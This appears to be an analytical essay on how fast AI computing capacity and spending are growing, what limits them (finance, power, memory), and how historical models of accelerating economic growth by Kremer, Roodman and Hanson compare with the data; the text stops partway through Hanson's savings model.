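Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest data centre was doubling every seven months. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. By November the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million, slightly above the trend. The largest site Epoch AI expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. If Hyperion reaches that level on schedule, the doubling time from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be about 11 months, so known building plans imply slower growth. But Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could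 be missing a larger site. At the end of 2025, the largest known site had only about 3% of the world's operating AI capacity.

Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. For leading language models, it has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year, which corresponds to a doubling time between 4.6 and 6 months. The trend covers the five largest models at any time. Its recent part is the least certain because companies now disclose little. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies may have kept larger runs secret, or growth may have slowed.

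| Quantity | What it measures | Annual growth | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Technical quality | 41% | 2 years | 1971–2014 |
| Operations per dollar (AI chips) | Price | 49% | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Installed AI capacity | Stock | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2025 |
| New AI capacity | Flow | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Largest AI data centre | Record | 3.3-fold | 7 months | August 2024 to mid-2026 |
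| Training compute | Size of the largest projects | 5-fold | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |

All the capacity figures are based on peak speeds, but useful work can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Software efficiency and task length

Two other fast trends often appear in the same charts, but neither measures hardware. One is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as less computation is needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If a new training method achieves last year's test score with a sixth of the operations, efficiency has risen 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated roughly that increase per year, which implies a doubling time of 4.6 months.

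Some writers multiply this by the growth of training compute to get "effective compute", which would now grow about 30-fold a year. The product may help predict what models can do, but it is the wrong number to compare with chip sales or electricity use, and it applies only to tasks that the new methods improve. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance is even harder to interpret. Epoch AI finds that it has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. These declines reflect better software, cheaper hardware and changes in sellers' profit margins.

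METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. This growth results from more computation, better algorithms, better data and other improvements together, so adding it to the growth in those inputs would count them twice. Doubling the time horizon also does not necessarily double what a model produces, which depends on how many copies run, what they cost and how much of the work consists of tasks like METR's.

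### Splitting growth into price and spending

New capacity is spending on chips times performance per dollar, so dividing its growth factor by that of performance per dollar gives the growth of spending:

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68

Spending on chips therefore grows by about 68% a year after inflation and doubles every 16 months. Higher spending accounts for 57% of the growth in new capacity on a logarithmic scale, and better value for money accounts for the other 43%.

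The 2.5-fold figure describes growth since 2024, while the 49% estimate also covers 2023, when performance per dollar was flat. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 68% a year, which would reduce the spending factor to 1.5. The 90% interval around the 49% estimate gives spending factors of 1.5 to 1.8.

Company accounts provide an independent check. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

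| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Change on the year before | – | −3% | 51% | 69% | 98% | 44% |

This growth averages 69% a year from 2024 to 2027, almost exactly the derived figure. The match is partly luck, because the totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, are not adjusted for inflation and end with an estimate. But they support a spending factor near 1.7. Nvidia's most recent sales grew faster, with reported data-centre revenue up 110% in a year to $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026.

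The same split works for the other series.

| Series | Total growth factor | Spending factor | Performance per dollar | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI capacity | 2.5 | 1.68 | 1.49 | 57% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.33 | 69% |
| Training compute | 5 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 78% |

The supercomputer row comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, in which performance doubled every nine months and cost doubled every 13. Performance per dollar improves at a similar rate in all three rows. The largest projects grow faster than the industry mainly because their budgets grow faster.

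Training compute rises twice as fast each year as new capacity, so each generation of large models uses a bigger share of the world's computing capacity, partly by training for longer. A single run still uses only a small fraction of it. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the chips operating at the end of 2025 could in principle perform about 10³⁰ in a year, some 2,000 times what Grok 4's training run needed. Even if real chips run well below their peak, that run used less than 1% of the total.

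Whole companies are closer to the limit, because they also need chips for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world triples its own, they will use about 80% within five years. Their capacity could then grow only as fast as the world's. If price-performance keeps improving at its present rate, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 every year to quadruple the world's capacity annually.

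### When spending would reach 1%, 5% and 10% of world product

If spending grows at a continuous rate g and world product at n, the share s of world product reaches a target s* after

t = ln(s* / s) / (g − n) years.

Here g is ln 1.68, or 0.518, and n is 0.030 for growth of 3% a year, so the share rises by a factor of about 1.63 each year. The size of the world economy matters less than the growth rates. Epoch AI describes $1 trillion as almost 1% of world product, and the table uses a round figure of $120 trillion for world product at market exchange rates.

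A forecast of spending on computing power could reasonably start from any of several figures. Nvidia's latest data-centre sales amount to $430 billion a year. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts just over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, or $840 billion a year. Epoch AI expects spending on all AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Adding these figures together would count some spending twice, because the cloud companies buy many of Nvidia's chips.

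| Starting point | Share now | Reaches 1% | Reaches 5% | Reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre sales ($430 billion) | 0.36% | 2.1 years (late 2028) | 5.4 years (early 2032) | 6.8 years (mid-2033) |
| Four companies' capital expenditure ($840 billion) | 0.70% | 0.7 years (mid-2027) | 4.0 years (late 2030) | 5.4 years (early 2032) |
| All AI capital expenditure ($1 trillion) | 0.83% | 0.4 years (early 2027) | 3.7 years (mid-2030) | 5.1 years (late 2031) |

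Doubling the starting figure brings each date forward by only about 17 months. The middle row reaches 10% after about seven years with a spending factor of 1.5, and after a little under five years with a factor of 1.8. If world product were a tenth smaller than assumed, every date would come less than three months earlier.

A share of 1% would not be extraordinary. American investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter forecast that AI spending will reach 2.4% of American GDP in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.4% for the first quarter, up from 0.7% before the boom. Most of the gap comes from how they define the share. Wachter and Wachter divide the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP, whereas Epoch AI counts only investment within the United States, and only the part of computer spending that exceeds its earlier trend.

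By Wachter and Wachter's figures, private fixed investment, including housing, factories and vehicles, is about 17% of American GDP. If the ratio were the same worldwide, AI spending at 10% of world GDP would take up more than half of all private investment. Either other investment would shrink, or people would consume a smaller share of their income. The 68% growth rate is therefore arithmetically possible through the late 2020s, but it probably can't last far into the 2030s unless the economy grows faster.

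Growth forecasts for 2027 are already below that rate. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion that year, about 37% more than the $720 billion to $740 billion they plan for 2026. If their spending grew 40% a year, it would take almost nine years to reach 10% of world product.

### Whether the money will run out first

Companies could run short of money well before their spending reaches any given share of world product. Rich firms first funded the boom from their own profits, which no longer cover it. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% in one day in October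 after revenue and profit fell short of forecasts, though worries about its search business also contributed.

Further growth therefore depends increasingly on borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are willing to provide the money, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced $50 billion of infrastructure. Investors have since committed nearly that much in loans to separate companies that own the chips and buildings and lease them out.

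The largest loan, of $34.5 billion, pays for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion carries 8.5% interest, has no such promise from Broadcom and would be repaid last. Google gives similar support to the loans for the buildings.

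This is good evidence that a young company can raise tens of billions of dollars against future revenue, but weaker evidence that one could raise trillions. The package equals about three weeks of the four companies' current capital expenditure, and most of it needed a promise from a supplier that profits from the sale. Suppliers can make only a limited number of such promises. Google's own free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and lenders who rely on Google still depend on AI earning enough.

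The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which could require almost $7 trillion. Although this is presented as a huge financing challenge, spreading the total over 2026 to 2030 implies that annual spending growth will slow from 68% to about 33%. If it kept growing at 68%, spending would total about $13 trillion over the same five years.

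Rising revenue is the best reason to expect these limits to loosen. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. As revenue rises, the labs can sign larger leases, and lenders can rely on a longer record of payments. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand for computing power still exceeded supply.

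But revenue has to keep growing about as fast as spending, and it starts from a much smaller base. On the figures above, the two labs' combined revenue was around 7% of annual AI capital expenditure. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because cloud businesses also sell to other customers and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Growth rates are a better guide than this ratio. Amazon's capital expenditure on its cloud business, AWS, rose by 102% in a year, while the company expects AWS revenue to grow by a little over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If spending growth across the industry eventually slows to 40% a year, in line with revenue, new capacity will grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

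The financing argument therefore holds for the next year or two, and Epoch AI claims no more than that. After that, growth can continue at the current rate only if AI earns a noticeable share of world income. Epoch AI warns that the scaling of computing is unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

### Sites, power and memory

Even companies with enough money have to wait for buildings and electricity. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Companies can start each site two years before they need it, so a fixed delay doesn't limit the growth rate, but it does force them to commit early. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, companies starting a site today must plan for annual additions almost seven times the present level, at about three times the present spending. If they lose confidence in that forecast, completions slow two years later.

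The expansion of computing power shows signs of strain. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital expenditure by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The hourly rent for the same AI chip has risen by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though new chips offer better value. Land with a large power connection and completed permits is scarce, and Anthropic made deals with several developers partly to get such sites sooner.

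Power use grows more slowly than computing because chips become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Subtracting the growth rates gives a doubling time of about 23 months for computation per watt at these sites. Electricity supply would have to grow far faster than it ever has to keep up with even the power record.

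Limited electricity supply is likely to stop AI spending from growing to 10% of world product, even if lenders do not. On the middle row of the table, spending would reach that share in early 2032, at about $14 trillion a year. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 280 gigawatts of new capacity in one year, more than half the average output of all US power stations today. The figure would be lower if chips cost more per watt, but it would have to fall many times over before power companies could plausibly meet it.

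Memory may limit growth sooner. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need as an increasingly binding constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's working-memory chips and most of its high-bandwidth memory. High prices will encourage them to build more factories, so the shortage should be temporary. While it lasts, it reduces how much computing each dollar buys and may also limit the total amount of computing.

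### Growth at a fixed share of the economy

Suppose that spending on AI chips levels off at some fixed share of world product and so grows with it, by 3% a year. New capacity then grows by a factor of 1.49 × 1.03, or 1.53, a year. It doubles every 19 months instead of every nine, and nearly all the growth comes from price-performance.

Growth in installed capacity would slow more gradually. If additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retired old chips, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.65-fold in the third, eventually approaching 1.53-fold. Wear would make little difference, because Google expects servers to last six years, and after six years of 49% annual improvement, equal capacity costs about an eleventh of its original price. The training compute of the largest models could keep growing faster by taking a larger share of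 the world's chips, but its growth would eventually slow to the same rate.

Price-performance can keep improving after spending on computing stops rising as a share of the economy, but perhaps not at 49% a year. Epoch AI puts the longer historical improvement in AI chips at about 30% a year. At that rate, with spending at a fixed share of the economy, computing power would double every 2.4 years. Part of the recent speed may also depend on the spending boom, since growing sales pay for new designs and factories. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year. If that continued, and research effort grew by only 1% a year because researchers' wages rose along with budgets, the growth rate of transistor counts would halve about every 12 years. Other sources of price-performance gains might fade more slowly, and AI might do some of the research.

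If an economy spends a steady share of its output on computing, the best estimate is that computing power will double every 1.6 to 2.4 years for the next decade or so. Hanson's doubling time of two years is in the middle of that range. The doubling times of five to nine months apply to a period when the share is rising.

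## Extrapolating past accelerations in growth

To match computing power that doubles every two years, the world economy would have to grow about twelve times as fast as it does now. Its growth has sped up by a larger factor before. In De Long's preferred series, the economy's doubling time fell from about 900 years in the centuries before 1500 to 15 years in the late 20th century. Some forecasters who extrapolate this history see one continuous acceleration along a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Others see long periods of steady growth separated by a few jumps in the growth rate, and expect another jump.

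### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation of why growth would accelerate continuously. Everyone has some chance of having a useful idea, which everyone else can then use, so a larger population improves technology faster. Better technology raises output, which feeds more people, who have more ideas.

A hyperbola follows in a few lines. Let P be population and A the level of technology, and let output be Y = A P^α. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. In Kremer's account of premodern times, population grew until income per person fell to a subsistence level m:

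Y / P = m, so A = m P^(1−α)

The growth rate of A is then (1 − α) times the growth rate of P. If each person adds equally to the growth of technology, A grows at the rate gP, where g is a constant. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of P = gP / (1 − α), so dP/dt = gP² / (1 − α)

This is the 1960 population equation with k = 1, now with an economic explanation. World product follows the same curve because income per person is constant.

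The result depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In a more general version, technology grows according to dA/dt = a P^b A^c, and a low value of c means that past discoveries make the next ones harder. The growth rate of population is then proportional to P^B, where

B = b − (1 − c)(1 − α)

Each doubling of population multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. A positive B leads to a singularity, a B of zero gives exponential growth, and a negative B makes growth slow down. With b = 1 and α = 2/3, B is 1 if c is 1, 2/3 if c is 0, and 0 if c is −2.

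That threshold is close to a modern estimate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, derives a value of about −2.1 for c from the work of Bloom and his co-authors on the American economy since 1930, which would make B very slightly negative. But eighty-five years of American research are a poor guide to the Neolithic. Kremer estimated B directly from world population up to 1960 and got 1.03 or 1.22, depending on the specification.

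### Dates for infinity

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) looked for a singularity in population, world product and stock market indices. They fitted a plain hyperbolic curve to population from the year 0 to 1998, and it reached infinity in 2078. The fit is worse than it looks on a chart, because its published constants give about 11 million people in the year 0, compared with about 300 million in their data.

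The two physicists then allowed growth to oscillate around the curve, with swings that shorten as the singularity approaches. This gave a date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years, for both population and world product. De Long derived early world product from population, so the agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it seems. The oscillations also add free parameters, which the physicists acknowledge always improve a fit.

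Johansen and Sornette treated the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, not as a forecast of infinite output. They thought the change might already have begun, because population growth had peaked in about 1970. This makes the forecast hard to refute, since both a boom and a slowdown would count as a new regime.

Roodman built randomness into the growth process itself. In simplified form, his equation is

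growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world product, s measures how productively people reinvest output, and δ is a small constant loss. Shocks feed into later growth, so an epidemic in one century can delay everything that follows. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, and almost none avoid it.

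The median date changes fairly little with the choice of data. It was 2060 in a version that went back a million years and used annual figures after 1950, and 2041 when Roodman kept only one figure per decade after 1950. Raising or lowering all the ancient estimates by up to a factor of 2.7 moved the preferred date only to 2043 or 2050.

Other fits of the same model are much less reassuring. Fitted to population alone, it gives a median explosion date of 2175. Fitted to income per person, it puts the typical explosion before 6600 BCE. A model with one variable apparently cannot describe both thousands of years of near-constant living standards and the recent rise.

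The infinity in these forecasts comes partly from treating time as continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) shows that a model which reaches infinity in continuous time has no singularity when growth happens in separate steps. The numbers still become enormous, so the forecast of extreme growth remains. A physical limit can change the outcome more. When Roodman added a natural resource that production uses up, a simulated economy that had been heading for infinity collapsed to zero instead.

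### Growth in steps

Hanson's alternative is a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. In 2000, he fitted two versions to 54 estimates of world product going back two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred fit | Largest since | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
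| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The four-term sum switches quickly from one term to the next, but the real transition to industry was slow, so the fit needs an extra 58-year term to bridge the gap. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for that term. His preferred version drops it and combines each pair of modes, x and y, with the formula

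(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated that a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He explains the difference by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

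The average error was 1.7% for the preferred fit and 1.8% for the four-term sum, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the step models because each has eight free parameters (four starting levels and four growth rates in the sum, for example), whereas a simple hyperbola has three. The step models also have less theory behind them. Roodman objects that, taken literally, they imply that the seeds of every economic revolution existed two million years ago and have taken different lengths of time to become visible. Hanson suggests instead that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

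### A next doubling time measured in weeks

Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will speed growth up by about as much as earlier ones did. Output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. He adds a third ratio by treating the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode. Maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years, so output under hunting doubled roughly 150 times as fast as brain size had. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

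Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision comes from having only three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. The four-term version has four ratios, including two small ones on either side of the unnamed mode, and gives next doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Changing how the formula joins the same modes therefore increases the gap between the shortest and longest estimates from about a week to about four years.

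The estimate also relies on the 6.3-year doubling time, but the world economy has never grown that fast. If industry's true doubling time is the 24 years seen today, the industrial economy grows only 38 times as fast as the farming economy did. Applying that ratio again gives a next doubling time of almost eight months, while the hunting-to-farming ratio gives five weeks. Either would still be far shorter than the doubling time of computing power.

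The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of world product as farming or hunting did, the preferred fit puts the transition in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when Hanson published the fit. Using brain growth as the guide gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120. In his first version, in 1998, Hanson expected the transition within about 50 years. He later allowed a century or so in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias.

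He has tried to test the idea on prehistory. His model implies that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists have since found stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't help us choose between steps and a hyperbola, because continuous acceleration also predicts gradual change.

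If every growth mode lasted for a similar number of doublings and each was a hundred times faster than the last, the durations of the modes would add up to a finite total, as the shrinking doubling times in hyperbolic growth do. Hanson doesn't extend the sequence that far, and expects the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

### Journals as the source of the industrial mode

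If a new mode of growth has its own constant rate from the start, it should exist inside the old economy long before it dominates. Hanson therefore looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years before industry took over. Scientific journals fitted, because Price found that their number had doubled every 15 years from about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. Hanson suggested that the industrial mode might be a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write to one another, whereas earlier knowledge had spread from place to place with seeds and tools.

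Hanson says the coincidence supports this "only weakly", and the support may be weaker still. The 15-year match applies to the four-term sum, whereas his preferred fit has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Matching that requires a broader and faster-growing measure of scientific activity, and the number of American engineers, which doubled every ten years, did not grow quite fast enough. Later counts also show that the scientific literature grew more slowly at first. With so many activities to choose from, some are bound to have grown at roughly the right rate by chance.

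The same reasoning makes computing an obvious candidate for the next mode. Hanson found it suggestive that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades. But he points out that fast-growing activities almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Only a process that changes the rest of the economy can keep growing that fast, and a long record of fast growth isn't enough to identify such a process in advance.

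### How the forecasts have done since 2000

Hanson's preferred fit implies a growth rate for every year. The rate is a weighted average of farming's 0.08% and industry's 11.0%, both continuous, and industry's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.0103 (t − 2020))),

where t is the year and 0.0103 is 0.094 times the difference between the two rates. Converted to annual rates, growth should have been 5.1% in 2000 and 5.9% in 2026, and should reach 6.6% in 2050 and 8.0% in 2100 on its way to 11.6%.

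Actual growth has been slower than these extrapolations, and its rate has not risen. Roodman notes that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. Since then it has grown about 3% a year.

| | World product in 2026 (2000 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Hanson's preferred fit | 4.0 |
| Hanson's four-term sum | 3.3 |
| Actual, official figures | 2.5 |
| Actual, with De Long's allowance for new goods | 2.9 |

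The last row is the fairer comparison because Hanson's data included that allowance. Both forecasts were still too high, and the version he preferred was less accurate.

The four-term sum also did better in an earlier test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the 20th century, very close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred form predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 rather than 2020. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. Moving the midpoint to 2060 would lower the forecast for 2026 from 4.0 to 3.0, which is almost exactly right. But the forecast would still show growth rising steadily since 2000, when it actually fell.

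Growth on the way to Roodman's median date can already be checked against the data. On a smooth curve with his B of 0.55 that reaches a singularity in 2047, world product would grow by 6.7% a year in 2019 and 9% in 2026, rising by 69% between those years. It actually rose by about 23%, and the pandemic explains only a small part of the gap.

The predicted date has also moved later. Using Roodman's data only up to 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved the median back 16 years, to 2047, so the singularity came only about three years closer. De Long's data, also cut off at 2000, gave a median date of 2022.

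### Poor data and the case for a single break

The sharpest criticism of both readings concerns the evidence before 1500. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also fitted the growth equation to population data ending in 1700. The exponent B came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth.

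The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration, replied to Garfinkel with a simple check. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold rise. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, which is well within the range of published estimates. Christiano accepted that errors of this size were easily possible, and that without the figures for those centuries there is little evidence of acceleration between the start of farming and 1500.

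Roodman's sensitivity test shifted all the ancient estimates in the same direction, so it does not resolve Garfinkel's worry that individual figures are wrong in unknown directions, or that someone made them up using a theory of how populations grow.

Garfinkel thinks a single break around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola. Premodern economies depended on plants and muscles for energy, most people were farmers with no schooling, and hardly anyone did organised research. He finds it implausible that population size explains most of the difference in growth between these economies and modern ones. In the economic historian Robert Allen's well-known account of the Industrial Revolution, trade raised English wages while coal stayed cheap, which made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

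Christiano mainly answers that growth accelerated over several centuries after 1500, the only long period with tolerable data, and that two constant growth rates with a sudden switch between them fit those centuries badly. He adds that a sudden break is less likely if growth had many causes, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel replies that a transition can take a few hundred years and still happen only once, and that many of the causes did reinforce one another. The evidence from before 1500 doesn't clearly favor either reading. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls past data only a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, even though its author relies on the feedback loop in a larger argument about this century.

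Another acceleration may be likely even if past growth was not hyperbolic. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, the odds of at least one more jump are above 50%. That estimate has no deadline, and there is deep disagreement about how to calculate the odds for a given period. There have been two jumps in about 12,000 years, so if jumps are equally likely in every century, the chance of one in the next hundred years is under 2%.

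If jumps in growth are instead equally likely in every doubling of output, the chance of one in the next century is around 40%. On Roodman's figures, world product has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, or about eight times per jump, and at today's pace it would double about four times in the next century. Counting by doublings makes more sense if economic activity produces breakthroughs. With only two past jumps, though, both percentages are rough illustrations.

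### The slowdown since 1960

Recent data are much better and count against continuous acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth* (Christiano 2017) lists how long each doubling of world product took, using De Long's series without the allowance for new goods.

| Doubling completed in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

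With Roodman's B of 0.55, each doubling should take about 68% as long as the one before. After the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, the next two should have taken about ten and seven years, but each took about 20.

Christiano still thought in 2017 that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". He argued that growth had stalled before, between 1860 and 1940, when two consecutive doublings each took 40 years. He considered extrapolating forty years of slower growth at least as speculative as extrapolating thousands of years of acceleration. A reader replied that the present stall is different. World product has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen by almost half, and the reader could find no earlier case in which three doublings failed to raise the growth rate. The reply is a persuasive criticism of the hyperbola but weaker evidence about the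 distant future, because the cause of the slowdown might not last.

In Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander proposes a reason that growth stopped accelerating, and credits most of the good ideas to a conversation with Christiano. For most of history, more output meant more food, which meant more people and so more inventors. In the 20th century, parents began having fewer children than they could afford. Extra output then raised incomes instead, which broke the loop. Industry had made up for some of the missing people with machines, but Alexander notes that machines can't invent things.

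Davidson reaches the same conclusion from growth theory. Labour, capital and technology all used to increase when output increased, and together they had increasing returns, so growth accelerated. Once higher output stopped producing more workers, capital and technology were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Davidson dates the break to the late 19th century, while Alexander dates it to about 1960. The dates may differ because birth rates fell earlier in the richest countries than in the world as a whole.

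Population growth does not fully explain economic growth. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Alexander answers that a growing share of people became researchers, which offset both the slower population growth and the rising difficulty of finding ideas. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these forces cancelled out for two centuries, and Roodman regards the steadiness of growth as the harder thing to explain.

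Growth may also have slowed because productivity rises by constant amounts rather than by a constant percentage, which would not require a broken feedback loop. Philippon argued this earlier, and Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence for it across countries and periods. They also find that professional forecasts follow this pattern. If they are right, a falling growth rate is normal, and neither a hyperbola nor a constant growth mode is a good guide to the coming decades. However, constant amounts cannot explain the long acceleration before 1960 unless the amounts used to increase.

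### Whether AI could repair the loop

Alexander and Christiano think AI could let money buy more researchers again. An economy that earns more could buy more computing power, run more AI researchers, improve technology faster and earn more still. The AI would not have to be much cleverer than people. AI would also avoid a limit in Kremer's loop, because a company can add machines much faster than families can raise children.

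The argument requires AI to replace researchers, not just help them. In a reply to a reader, Alexander accepted that tools that double each researcher's output would not be enough, because a second copy of the tool would not double the same person's output again. Growth would jump once and then depend on the number of human researchers, as before. The argument also requires that research not get harder so quickly that the extra researchers only keep growth constant, which is the condition that B stay above zero.

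If the loop does restart, the old curves will be a poor guide to when. The dates of 2047 and 2052 are based on how fast food supply increased the population and a larger population produced more ideas. A loop that runs on machines would depend on the cost of chips, the supply of electricity and the share of research that AI can do, none of which appears in the historical series. Christiano's forecast allows for this better than the fitted curves do. He expected the economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years, but had little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In the earliest case, the economy would double in the decade after 2025, growing by an average of about 7% a year, compared with the 3.1% that the IMF forecasts for 2026.

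## What savings, returns and bottlenecks allow

To grow faster, an economy must put more of its resources into new factories, skills and research, or get a better return on what it invests. A curve fitted to past growth doesn't show where the extra investment or higher return would come from. Hanson's paper comparing the four doubling times also includes a small model of saving and investment, which shows how much investment and what return a given growth rate requires.

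### The model

Hanson counts as capital anything that helps make products, including a musician's skills. People can use capital to make either things to consume or more capital.

| Symbol | Meaning | 1995 value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Growth rate of population | 1.4% |
| g | Growth rate of consumption per person | 2.0% |
| p | Discount rate, at which people value the future less than the present | 3% |
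| a | Risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| r | Market return, which investors receive | 5% |
| s | Savings, the fraction of capital that people use to make more capital | 34% |
| A | Total return on capital after wear, including benefits to people who didn't invest | 10% |
| i | Internality, the fraction of the total return that the investor gets | 50% |

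Hanson picked 50% for i "somewhat arbitrarily". Three equations connect the symbols:

r = p + a g

r = i A(s)

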